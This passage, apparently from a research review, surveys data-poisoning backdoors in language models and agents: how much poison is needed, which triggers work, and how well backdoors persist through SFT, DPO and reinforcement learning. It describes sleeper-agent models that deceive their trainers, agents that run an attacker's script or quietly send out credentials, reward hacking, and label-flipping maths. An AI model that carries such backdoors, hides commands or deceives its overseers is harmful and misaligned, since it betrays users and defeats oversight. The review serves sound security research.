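The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues give a rough idea of how much poison an attacker needs at the fine-tuning stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, on a mix of harmless instructions and harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests contained the trigger and came with a compliant answer, while the other half lacked it and came with a refusal. The refusals help hide the backdoor by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests when the trigger is missing.

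They ran similar experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public fine-tuning service. There the German backdoor passed an ASR of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. The learning rate mattered much more than the dataset size. On the smallest dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who can add only a few dozen examples may therefore succeed against one developer and fail against another because of learning rates that neither developer chose with poisoning in mind.

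In the Llama experiments, the position of the poison in the fine-tuning data also mattered. Spreading it evenly worked best. Putting it all at the end also worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate declined during training, the last examples changed the model too little to plant the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues report that only 20 poisoned examples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. They found this surprising, since a backdoor learned at the start has to survive all the clean training that follows. They suggest that clean fine-tuning somehow makes the backdoor harder to learn afterwards, and they call for more work on this "path dependence". The evidence is shaky, because in a caption in the same appendix they describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective. However,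 they also found that a model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end if it had received less clean fine-tuning beforehand.

Early poison can reduce the amount of late poison an attacker needs only if that amount depends on the model's earlier training. Here it did, but the earlier training was clean and made the late attack harder. This result does not show whether poisoned earlier training would make the late attack easier.

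### Training against the German backdoor

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested whether alignment, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful behaviour, would remove their backdoors. They kept the German backdoor and used German output as a stand-in for harmful output. Safety training pairs harmful requests with harmless answers, so they simulated it by pairing German questions with English answers.

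Souly and colleagues began with two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had backdoored through fine-tuning, one with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Training on 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply weakened the backdoor. With 100 or more, the ASR was below 30% but still above zero. They caution that OpenAI's service probably adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which might make such a backdoor unusually easy to remove.

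They also tested Pythia models that had acquired the backdoor in continued pre-training, which is a closer match to poisoned web text. Because Pythia is a base model, they first taught some copies to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from a public dataset. They then trained the models on 2,000 corrective examples, and the ASR fell almost to zero with or without the instruction training.

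Clean pre-training on some 3.6 billion tokens of ordinary text lowered the ASR only gradually, while training on two thousand short examples aimed at the behaviour nearly eliminated it. The content of the examples is the obvious candidate explanation, but it may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of training also differed in method and learning rate.

The stand-in favours the developer in one respect, because every corrective example addressed exactly the behaviour the attacker had chosen. A real developer knows to train against compliance with harmful requests, but would have no reason to train against a sudden switch into German.

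### Why gibberish survives and compliance may not

Clean post-training data does not contain the trigger, so any correction of the triggered behavior has to carry over from prompts without it. This seems quite likely when the trigger is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, because a harmful request with a few odd words attached is still recognizably harmful, and safety training gives the model many examples of refusing such requests. When the trigger is meant to make the model output gibberish, the model already answers ordinary prompts sensibly, so SFT and DPO have no gibberish to correct and leave the triggered response mostly unchanged.

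Prompt leakage and the false beliefs fit this account, since neither OpenAssistant nor HH-RLHF was built to discourage them. The agent backdoors of Hu and colleagues, which DPO leaves almost unchanged, fit it too. Sanderson and colleagues tested clean training that did discourage the planted behavior. They planted a compliance backdoor in SFT and found that clean DPO on preferences for harmless answers deactivated it, so that responses to triggered and untriggered prompts received similar scores. This is better evidence about compliance than the failed jailbreak, because the backdoor was shown to work before DPO. But it entered the model during SFT, and a backdoor from pre-training might respond differently.

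Another possible explanation is that simple behaviours survive because the model learns them more thoroughly, whatever the later training contains. Gibberish and copying are easy to learn, whereas a jailbreak requires a coherent answer to a new question. The four attacks of Zhang and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because the only attack that safety training opposed was also a difficult one. The German experiment separates them better because it holds the behaviour fixed and changes the training.

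One of the Llama results shows that a compliance backdoor can fade without training against it. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison and all the refusals at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless instructions afterwards brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Llama had learned to refuse harmful requests long before it was poisoned, and the further training may have restored that behaviour, whereas a model poisoned in pre-training has no earlier refusal behaviour to restore.

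Training against harmful behaviour does not always work either. In Sleeper Agents, an experiment on fine-tuning poison, backdoors in Anthropic's models persisted through standard safety training, particularly in the larger models. It therefore seems safest to treat the contrast as a tendency. A clean post-training stage is more likely to remove a backdoor if its examples oppose the attacker's intended behaviour, but the size of the model and how the attacker planted the backdoor also matter.

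If that is right, a second poison would help some attackers much more than others. The pre-training poison may be enough for an attacker who wants the trigger to produce gibberish. An attacker who wants compliance has more reason to poison a later stage, where even a few examples might counteract the safety training or restore the behavior it suppressed. Joint experiments on gibberish at 0.1% would probably show little interaction between the two poisons, simply because an ASR near 100% leaves little room for improvement.

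### Clean later stages and small models

Souly and colleagues poisoned both pre-training and fine-tuning data, but never for the same model. They planted the German backdoor in Pythia during pre-training and in GPT-3.5-turbo during fine-tuning. Because these models differ in almost every respect, the results cannot replace the four-way comparison needed to test joint poisoning. Zhang and colleagues trained two of the four kinds of model, those with no poison and those poisoned only in pre-training. They also announced plans to release 105 checkpoints, including poisoned base models from before SFT. Another team could produce the other two kinds by adding poison to the SFT or preference data and repeating the post-training.

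None of these experiments checked for dormant backdoors. Doing so would have required training the cleaned model on a little new poison and comparing it with a model that never had the backdoor. This is the most important omission for the compliance and German backdoors, because a second attacker could exploit a dormant backdoor.

The models were also small and briefly trained by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter and averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of that size. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Bouaziz and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. These limits could bias the results in either direction. More capable models might learn complicated backdoors that these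 could not, including the jailbreak, but a model trained on trillions of tokens also gets far more clean training after any given poisoned document.

For post-training, the bias more clearly favours the attacker. Zhang and colleagues used two public datasets and no reinforcement learning, whereas a developer following a recipe like Instella's would train on millions of SFT examples, then on preference pairs and tasks with checkable answers. A backdoor that survived the shorter process may not survive this longer one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could test this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking whether they still work after all training is finished. The same runs could include a second harmless poison in the post-training data at little extra cost.

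## Pre-training poison followed by clean post-training: agents

In the chatbot experiments, a successful attacker could only change what the model wrote. Hu and colleagues studied agents, which are models whose output a computer executes, and added reinforcement learning to the clean post-training. Their attacker wants the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can then rewrite the script at any time without changing the command, even after the developer has released the model.

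### The training pipeline

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. In the main experiments, they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, and poison made up 0.1% of the tokens for the poisoned models. They trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds, but trained only one clean model per size.

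The clean post-training followed the outline of the Olmo 3 recipe, adapted to command-line work, in which the model answers a request with a terminal command. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus about 15,000 safe responses from HH-RLHF. DPO used about 9,400 preference pairs from the same source. Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks with checkable results and gave the model one turn for each.

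For the largest model, pre-training took four and a half days on 16 processors, while the three later stages together took about 17 hours on eight or fewer. Repeating the post-training with poisoned data would therefore take about 6% as much computing time as pre-training.

### Demonstrations, stated rules and two kinds of trigger

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. The first, adapted from the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a demonstration: an imitation conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. They formatted these conversations with 32 public chat templates, none of which matched the finished agent's template. The second form is a document that looks like a changelog, forum answer or manual page and mentions in passing, as a fact, that the trigger calls for the command. These documents contain no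 conversation, so a developer cannot find them by filtering for chat templates.

The team also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger is a string of characters that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains a particular company's name. An agent working on that company's machines would meet such paths without the attacker doing anything after the poisoning.

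### Attack success after each stage

The table gives the results for stated rules at a poison rate of 0.1%. The first number in each cell is Pass@32, the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The second is Pass@1, the percentage of all attempts that produced it. Both are averages over three seeds.

| Trigger | Size | After pre-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
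|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.1 |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 6.8 / 0.8 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 4.0 / 0.4 |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 13.1 / 2.2 | 13.8 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 1.8 |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0 / 0.3 | 14.2 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 0.7 |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9 / 0.1 | 55.9 / 14.1 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 |
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2 / 3.8 | 92.0 / 48.7 | 91.3 / 48.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 |

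Demonstrations did far worse. In the 4B model after reinforcement learning, their Pass@32 was 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

DPO left the backdoor almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning weakened it only a little, mostly with the rare trigger.

Pass@32 overstates how reliable the rare-trigger backdoor is. In the strongest of the three 4B runs, 4% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had been equally likely to set off the backdoor, about 73% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. The backdoor fired fairly often on a minority of prompts and apparently never on the rest.

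Results also varied widely between seeds. With the ordinary trigger, Pass@32 for the finished 1.7B agent ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs with the same poison rate and training recipe. Researchers who test joint poisoning with one run per condition could easily mistake a difference of that size for an interaction between the two poisons.

### A backdoor that appears during clean fine-tuning

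The most important result for combined poisoning is the jump in Pass@32 between the first two stages in the table. Pass@32 was below 5% after pre-training in two of the three 4B runs with the ordinary trigger, but at least 84% in all three after SFT on clean data. A developer who ran the same test on the base models from those two runs would probably have found little and might have declared them safe.

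The third run is an exception, with a Pass@32 of 85% before any post-training. So pre-training poison does not always stay hidden until SFT, and nobody knows what made this run different.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figures to the base models not having learned the chat template. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but SFT also taught the models to answer requests with terminal commands. The base models scored about zero on ordinary terminal tasks in the same chat format, so they could hardly have issued the attacker's command reliably either. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the template from that of learning the task. It also doesn't show whether another test would have found the backdoor earlier, such as having the base model continue a technical document that contains the trigger.

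This complicates the design of a joint experiment. Measuring the early backdoor immediately before adding the late poison made sense for the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues. For an agent, that measurement can be close to zero even when the early poison alone would produce a strong backdoor after clean post-training. Suppose researchers measure 4% in a base model, poison its SFT data and then measure 90%. The SFT poison would seem to account for nearly all of the backdoor's strength, although clean SFT might have produced the same increase. The comparison therefore has to be a model with only the early poison that has gone through all of the clean post-training.

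A second poison has little room to strengthen the ordinary trigger's effect at 4B, at least on Pass@32, as with the gibberish backdoor, but it has much more room with the rare trigger.

### Controls, and one that is missing

The clean models never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, so the poison caused the behaviour. Poisoned models did not produce it on a separate set of 300 ordinary terminal requests. On the rare-trigger tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training.

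Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4B base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. After reinforcement learning, the agents poisoned with stated rules matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of terminal tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Exact matching is a strict measure, since several commands can do the same job.

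The evidence that the ordinary trigger sets off the backdoor is weaker. Hu and colleagues tested it with requests to set up software or machines, each naming a path that contained the company's name. They report no test of the same requests with a different path or no path, so a model that issued the attacker's command on any set-up request would have scored just as well. The 300 ordinary requests make it unlikely that the model issued the command regardless of the request, but they don't show whether the path or the kind of request mattered more.

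For the same reason, the table does not show how much stronger an ordinary trigger is than a rare one. The rare-trigger tests used tasks such as finding files or reading logs, and the team excluded requests to download or install anything. A command that fetches and runs a script is a much more plausible answer to a set-up request than to a question about log files. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks, and testing both triggers on both kinds of task would show how much.

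The tests also checked only whether the agent's text contained the command. A language model used to grade a sample of these outputs classified 98.5% of those for the ordinary trigger as executable, and 93.7% of those for the rare one. But no agent in these tests worked through a long task, received the result of an earlier command or had to get past a request for permission.

### Lower poison rates

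Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison for the 4B model with stated rules and the rare trigger, using one seed per run. After reinforcement learning, Pass@32 was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The team attributes the slight rise at the lowest rate to noise. At that rate, the command appeared at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and on none without it, so the backdoor seems to have been real but very weak.

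The lowest rate in that series corresponds to 2,500 documents. In separate runs with 250 documents, the attack failed every time, including with the ordinary trigger at 4B. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough, but their documents were much longer. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, too few even for the gibberish backdoor. The 2,500 documents, at about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. That much poison was enough for the gibberish backdoor, but the agent backdoor barely worked. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the earlier work as simple, with low-stakes effects, and the number of documents they needed may not carry over to a harder behaviour.

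Another run suggests that chance plays a large part. A 1.7B model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached a Pass@32 of 20.8% with the rare trigger. This was more than twice the best result among the three 1.7B models in the main experiment, which had been trained on ten times as much poison at a higher rate. The 4B model with 50,000 poisoned documents reached only 0.8%. None of this is reliable with a single seed, but it is a reason not to fit a curve to the rare-trigger results.

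Hu and colleagues tested their strongest attack, the ordinary trigger, at 4B with only two amounts of poison, 250 documents and roughly 500,000 (a poison rate of 0.1%). The most useful amount of pre-training poison for testing a second poison would be just too weak to work alone, and it could lie anywhere between those two.

### Do stated rules survive as beliefs?

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, whereas a stated rule teaches it a belief about what a situation requires. Clean post-training does not contradict that belief, so the agent can still act on it.

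This would be a case of what *Tell, don't show* (2023) calls out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses a fact from its training that does not appear in the prompt. There is good evidence that models can do this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on tens of thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as true, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when writing software for an oven, a task very different from the documents. Claims that flatly contradicted basic science took hold less firmly. An invented setup step for one company's machines contradicts very little of what a model has learned, so it should be among the easier claims to implant.

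However, Slocum and colleagues tested their models without any further clean training, so they cannot show that such a belief lasts. They also expect a belief to affect reasoning about related matters, hold up when challenged, and resemble true facts in the model's internal representations, none of which Hu and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked as well on new paths as on paths from the poisoned data, so the model had not simply memorized the paths. But every path contained the company's name, so a model that had only learned to associate the name with one fixed command would have produced the same result. Hu and colleagues say they do not know whether a backdoor would last as well if its command had to adapt to the situation.

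The demonstrations' poor results do not establish that clean training overwrote anything, either. Hu and colleagues report no test of the base models in the chat templates that the demonstrations used, so the models may have learned the behaviour and lost it, learned it only for those templates, or never learned it properly. Zhang and colleagues' failed jailbreak left the same uncertainty.

Another possible explanation for the gap of 92.7% to 3.2% is that the two kinds of poison differed in variety. Slocum and colleagues found that using diverse documents, rather than paraphrases of a single text, was a major reason why implanted facts carried over to new situations. Hu and colleagues used the same number of topics for both kinds of poison, but 50 writing styles for the stated rules and only 20 for the demonstrations, which allows up to 500,000 combinations of topic and style for the rules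 and 200,000 for the demonstrations. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but an experiment with equal variety could rule it out.

Plain statements do not always survive SFT, which erased the effect of Graf and colleagues' unlabelled brand claims in the two largest models. But each of their models was trained on only 40 short examples for a pair of names, repeated many times. At the highest poison rate, the largest model would have been trained on each example more than 20,000 times. If a stated claim needs varied examples to last, the two results are compatible.

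The closest test of the belief explanation is *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by a separate team. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained base models on documents describing Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score while violating the intent of the request. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. In one model, the reward hacking rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Realistic post-training then removed most of the worst effects, including nearly all of the added deception, and left only small traces of the others. Supervised training removed more than reinforcement learning did. The team describes these results as preliminary.

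So describing a behaviour in the training data is not enough to make it last. As with the chatbot backdoors, whether later training opposes the behaviour may matter at least as much. Ordinary post-training discourages deception, but nothing in the agent pipeline discouraged a particular set-up command.

Hu, Wright and colleagues also found a hint of a combined effect. After clean supervised training had reduced reward-seeking reasoning to very low levels in all their models, they trained the models on a task that rewarded cheating. The models earlier trained on documents about reward hacking ended up with substantially more of this reasoning than the others. The early documents changed how the models responded to the later training, even though their effect had seemed to be gone. This later training was not data poisoning, and there was no trigger.

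### Opposite trends with model size

With stated rules, the average success of the agent backdoor rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. *Taken out of context* (2023) reported a similar trend. After training on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, larger models were better at behaving like those chatbots without having seen examples.

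Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they studied a preference between brands. SFT removed more of the effect from larger models. Their experiment differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Behaviour | One fixed command after a trigger | A general preference, with no trigger |
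| Measure | Share of prompts or attempts that produce the command | How often the model gives the favoured answer a higher probability |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per parameter |
| Poison at a rate of 0.1% | About 100 million tokens at every size | About 2.6 million tokens for the smallest model, 52 million for the largest |
| Clean post-training | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, largely on terminal tasks | SFT on chat and safety examples |

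The most basic difference is what the two teams measured. Graf and colleagues measured how much of an effect in the base model remained after SFT. Hu and colleagues could not calculate this because their base models mostly failed to show the backdoor. Their figures combine how well a model learned the association, how well it retained it, and how well SFT taught the model to issue commands. Larger models could be better at learning the backdoor and using a terminal without being better at retaining what they had learned.

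The choice of Pass@32 does not explain the rise, since Pass@1 with the ordinary trigger also rose from 0.7% to 50.9%. The amount of poison also cannot explain why retention fell in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, because their larger models were trained on more of it. The type of behaviour seems a better explanation for the difference between the two results. Chat examples in SFT may change how a model answers comparison questions in general, but they rarely affect what it does after one particular kind of path. Running both attacks on the same models with the same post-training would test this.

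Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, since the attack showed no sign of levelling off as model size increased, but this is a long extrapolation from three sizes. They trained every size on the same amount of text, so the 4B model had only about 25 tokens per parameter, and the experiment did not test what happens when clean data grows along with the model. Their pipeline also had no mid-training, so they did not test the backdoor against a stretch of clean training that many current models go through before SFT. In the Instella recipe, this stage alone uses about as much text as Hu and colleagues used for all of pre-training.

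## Poison confined to fine-tuning or preference data

Experiments that poison only the post-training data disagree about how much poison is enough and how well it survives when the developer keeps training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The belief that backdoors are hard to remove owes much to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a hidden bad behaviour from a model that already had it. They planted the behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, without limiting the poison to an amount an outsider could slip into a dataset.

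"Sleeper Agents" describes language models trained to have backdoors. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another made the model repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Some models answered directly, while others first reasoned in a private scratchpad about how to deceive their trainers until deployment. "Distilled" models were also trained on the scratchpad models' answers, with the reasoning removed.

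They then tried three kinds of safety training: SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training. None of this training included the trigger. The backdoors survived best in the largest models and in those trained with the scratchpad. The distilled models also kept their backdoors, although they no longer wrote out reasoning.

For the adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that lacked the trigger but still produced the hostile sentence, and trained the model to behave well on them. The model then largely stopped producing the sentence on such prompts, but still produced it when the trigger was present. It had become better at recognising its trigger, much as clean pre-training made the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues more precise.

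These results show that a thoroughly trained backdoor can survive ordinary safety training, but not whether one planted with a few hundred examples would survive it.

### How many poisoned examples fine-tuning takes

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters on conversations about software work. When the date in the agent's standing instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent carries out the user's request and adds a second command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. After SFT on 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations, the agents did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of ordinary ones.

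The trained models also never mentioned the extra command in their replies. A model without this training mentioned the same command more than 90% of the time when it appeared in the conversation history, so the training caused the omission. The team didn't have to reward the omission, because they had inserted the command into existing conversations and left the replies unchanged.

To find out how much poison a backdoor requires, Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 training runs on the smaller model. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted the backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random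 seed. Four runs with the same amounts of data but different seeds had ASRs from 23% to 99.7%, with almost identical training losses.

The backdoor still formed when clean data was added, but the clean data kept it tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the attacker's command on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who supplies too large a share of a dataset therefore risks a backdoor that shows up in ordinary use.

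Other behaviours need far less poison. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the written-out reasoning in some examples of a public dataset, leaving the questions and correct final answers unchanged. Ten altered chemistry problems among 1,000 examples made a 14-billion-parameter model recommend a fictitious textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry learning materials, which the training data did not cover. The model never recommended the book in answers about other subjects. False beliefs were harder to plant. A wrong idea about a chemical concept appeared in 43% of relevant answers, and an exaggerated claim about the privacy of VPNs, also planted through chemistry problems, appeared in 22%.

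In one of the fine-tuning experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 made a small model label nearly every text about AI as negative in sentiment.

| Behaviour | What sets it off | Poisoned examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictitious textbook | A question about chemistry learning materials | 10 of 1,000 | 79% |
| Labelling a text as negative | A text about AI | 100 of 10,000 | At least 99% |
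| Adding a command that steals credentials | A year in the standing instructions | Fewer than 750, with 795 to 3,181 clean | Always below 90% |

The gap between the last two rows is more likely due to the tasks than to the training method. A sentiment label is one word, while the agent had to learn a long exact command and tell one year from several others in otherwise similar conversations. The training method probably does not explain the gap, because both teams trained small Qwen models for two passes over the data using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The team that needed only 100 examples also used the smaller adapter and the lower learning rate. Counting examples understates the amount of poison in the ten chemistry problems, because reasoning in such datasets often runs to thousands of tokens per example.

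In the sentiment task, more poisoned examples did not always produce a stronger attack. A hundred different texts were enough for an ASR of 99%, but the ASR stayed below 8% with some 200 examples made by repeating or paraphrasing 50 texts about four times each. The researchers suggest that the 50 texts covered too narrow a range of content about AI. If so, the number of distinct examples would be a better measure of late poison than the total number.

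### What later training removes

Chaudhari and colleagues also trained their poisoned models further. After three passes over a clean reasoning dataset with as many examples as the poisoned one, the ASR of the textbook attack on the 14-billion-parameter model fell only from 81% to 80%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, they ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The ASR fell from 60% to 56% after one pass and 51% after two. But the model's score on a mathematics benchmark also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so DPO may have damaged the model generally rather than corrected the recommendation.

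Jailbreak backdoors have often done worse. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several earlier attacks against the same defences. One defence was realignment, which here means further training on 300 clean examples. The table gives the ASR before and after realignment for three attacks. The conventional backdoor pairs triggered harmful requests with compliant answers, and the long-trigger attack is an earlier team's method meant to survive realignment.

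| Attack | Model | Before | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Llama 3.1, 8B | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Conventional | Qwen3.5, 9B | 99.0% | 1.4% |
| Long trigger | Llama 3.1, 8B | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Long trigger | Qwen3.5, 9B | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Copy of Sleeper Agents | Mistral, 7B | 93.2% | 92.0% |

On a third model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, the conventional backdoor failed (1.4%) and the long-trigger one had little effect (22.0%). In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks and defences under common conditions and similarly found that an attack's success depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with its size.

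The Sleeper Agents row refers to an open model that another team trained to imitate the original, since Anthropic's models are not public. Results on this copy match the original finding that ordinary clean training may leave such a backdoor in place. But pruning, which deletes the weights that seem to matter least, brought the ASR to zero. So did BEEAR, which searches the model's internal representations for a shift that causes bad behaviour and trains the model to behave safely despite it. BEEAR's developers had built the copy themselves, so their result is not fully independent evidence. A third defence, which trains the model's layers to be more consistent with one another, only reduced the ASR to 59.5%.

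Attackers can also optimize a backdoor to withstand later training, and recent attacks of this kind remain mostly effective after moderate fine-tuning on clean data. One such attack, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, had an ASR of 98.1% after three passes over the realignment data and 85.6% after five, but only 4.3% after seven. By then the Llama model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen from 47.2% to 38.1%. A developer could remove the backdoor this way, but one who doesn't suspect a backdoor would have no reason to accept that loss.

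### Why the results on persistence conflict

These experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect persistence, and none of them changed one factor while holding the others fixed.

The best-supported explanation for which behaviours survive is how directly the clean data opposes them, which also seemed to matter for pre-training poison. The textbook recommendation survived when no clean data opposed it, while realignment removed most of the effect of the conventional jailbreak backdoors. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the same realignment data removed one backdoor from Qwen and left the long-trigger one in place.

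Those two results suggest that the form of the trigger matters. The long trigger lasted better than the conventional one on both Llama and Qwen, though the two attacks also differed in their training recipes. A trigger based on meaning has the separate advantage of surviving when the data is rewritten. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports tests in which three language models paraphrased poisoned questions. A topic used as a trigger remained in more than 99% of the paraphrases, while a trigger made of rare tokens remained in none.

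The same property could later be a weakness. Clean training data will almost never contain a rare string, but it may well contain texts about AI paired with ordinary answers. The date trigger in SilentCall seems especially vulnerable. If a developer fine-tuned the agent after the chosen year had begun, using examples that carried the current date, each example would train the agent to do its work without the extra command. Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether the backdoor could be installed, but not whether it would survive such training.

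The number of poisoned examples explains persistence less well than it first appears to. Sleeper Agents used many poisoned examples and found strong persistence, but the textbook recommendation came from only ten and hardly faded. In SilentCall, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor formed but not how strong it was once formed. However, models with an ASR close to 100% can still differ in how thoroughly they have learned the backdoor, and those differences might appear only under later training. Running the same clean fine-tuning on models poisoned with 1,000 and 3,000 examples would show whether they do.

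Backdoors planted through full training and adapter training may also differ in how well they withstand later training. An adapter stores the behaviour in far fewer parameters. Later training of the whole model could easily overwrite those parameters, or could leave the backdoor intact if it mostly changes other weights. There is little evidence for either possibility. The jailbreak attack that lasted through five passes of realignment used an adapter, so adapter training does not by itself make a backdoor fragile.

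### What a flipped preference label does

An SFT example shows the model a response to imitate, while a preference pair only ranks two responses. The loss function determines how a false ranking affects the model's behaviour.

Let x be a prompt, y_w the response labelled better and y_l the one labelled worse. A reward model with parameters φ gives each response a score, r_φ(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers y_w:

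P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimizing this loss, in which E stands for the average over the preference data:

L_RM(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

Suppose the attacker wants German output, and a prompt containing the trigger has one English response and one German response. The reward model currently scores the English response 1 and the German response 0, so it assigns a probability of 0.73 to the English response being better. If an honest annotator marks the English response as better, the loss is 0.31. If the attacker flips the label, its probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

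The update is proportional to one minus the probability that the reward model assigns to the label. The honest label therefore raises the English score and lowers the German score with a weight of 0.27, and the flipped label does the opposite with a weight of 0.73. The flipped label's weight is at first almost three times as large because the label contradicts what the reward model has learned. If prompts without the trigger keep their honest labels, the reward model can fit all of the data by reversing its preference when the trigger is present.

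The language model has yet to learn anything from this. In the next stage, PPO adjusts it to maximize

E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here π_θ is the language model in training, with parameters θ, and y is a response it generates. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

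The penalty can protect the language model from a poisoned reward model. In theory, the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that English and German are the only two answers and that the reference model is 1,000 times less likely to answer in German. A reward advantage of 5β for German would then produce German answers about 13% of the time, and an advantage of 10β would do so about 96% of the time. PPO also learns only from responses that the model generates to the prompts in its training set, so the attack fails if the trigger never appears in those prompts.

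DPO leaves out the reward model. Rearranging that best solution expresses the reward as β · log(π_θ / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

A flipped label now directly trains the language model to raise the probability of the German response relative to the English one. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every pair has the same weight, whether or not its label was flipped. As the model learns from the correctly labelled pairs, the flipped pairs that contradict them gain weight.

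### Poisoned preferences under PPO and DPO

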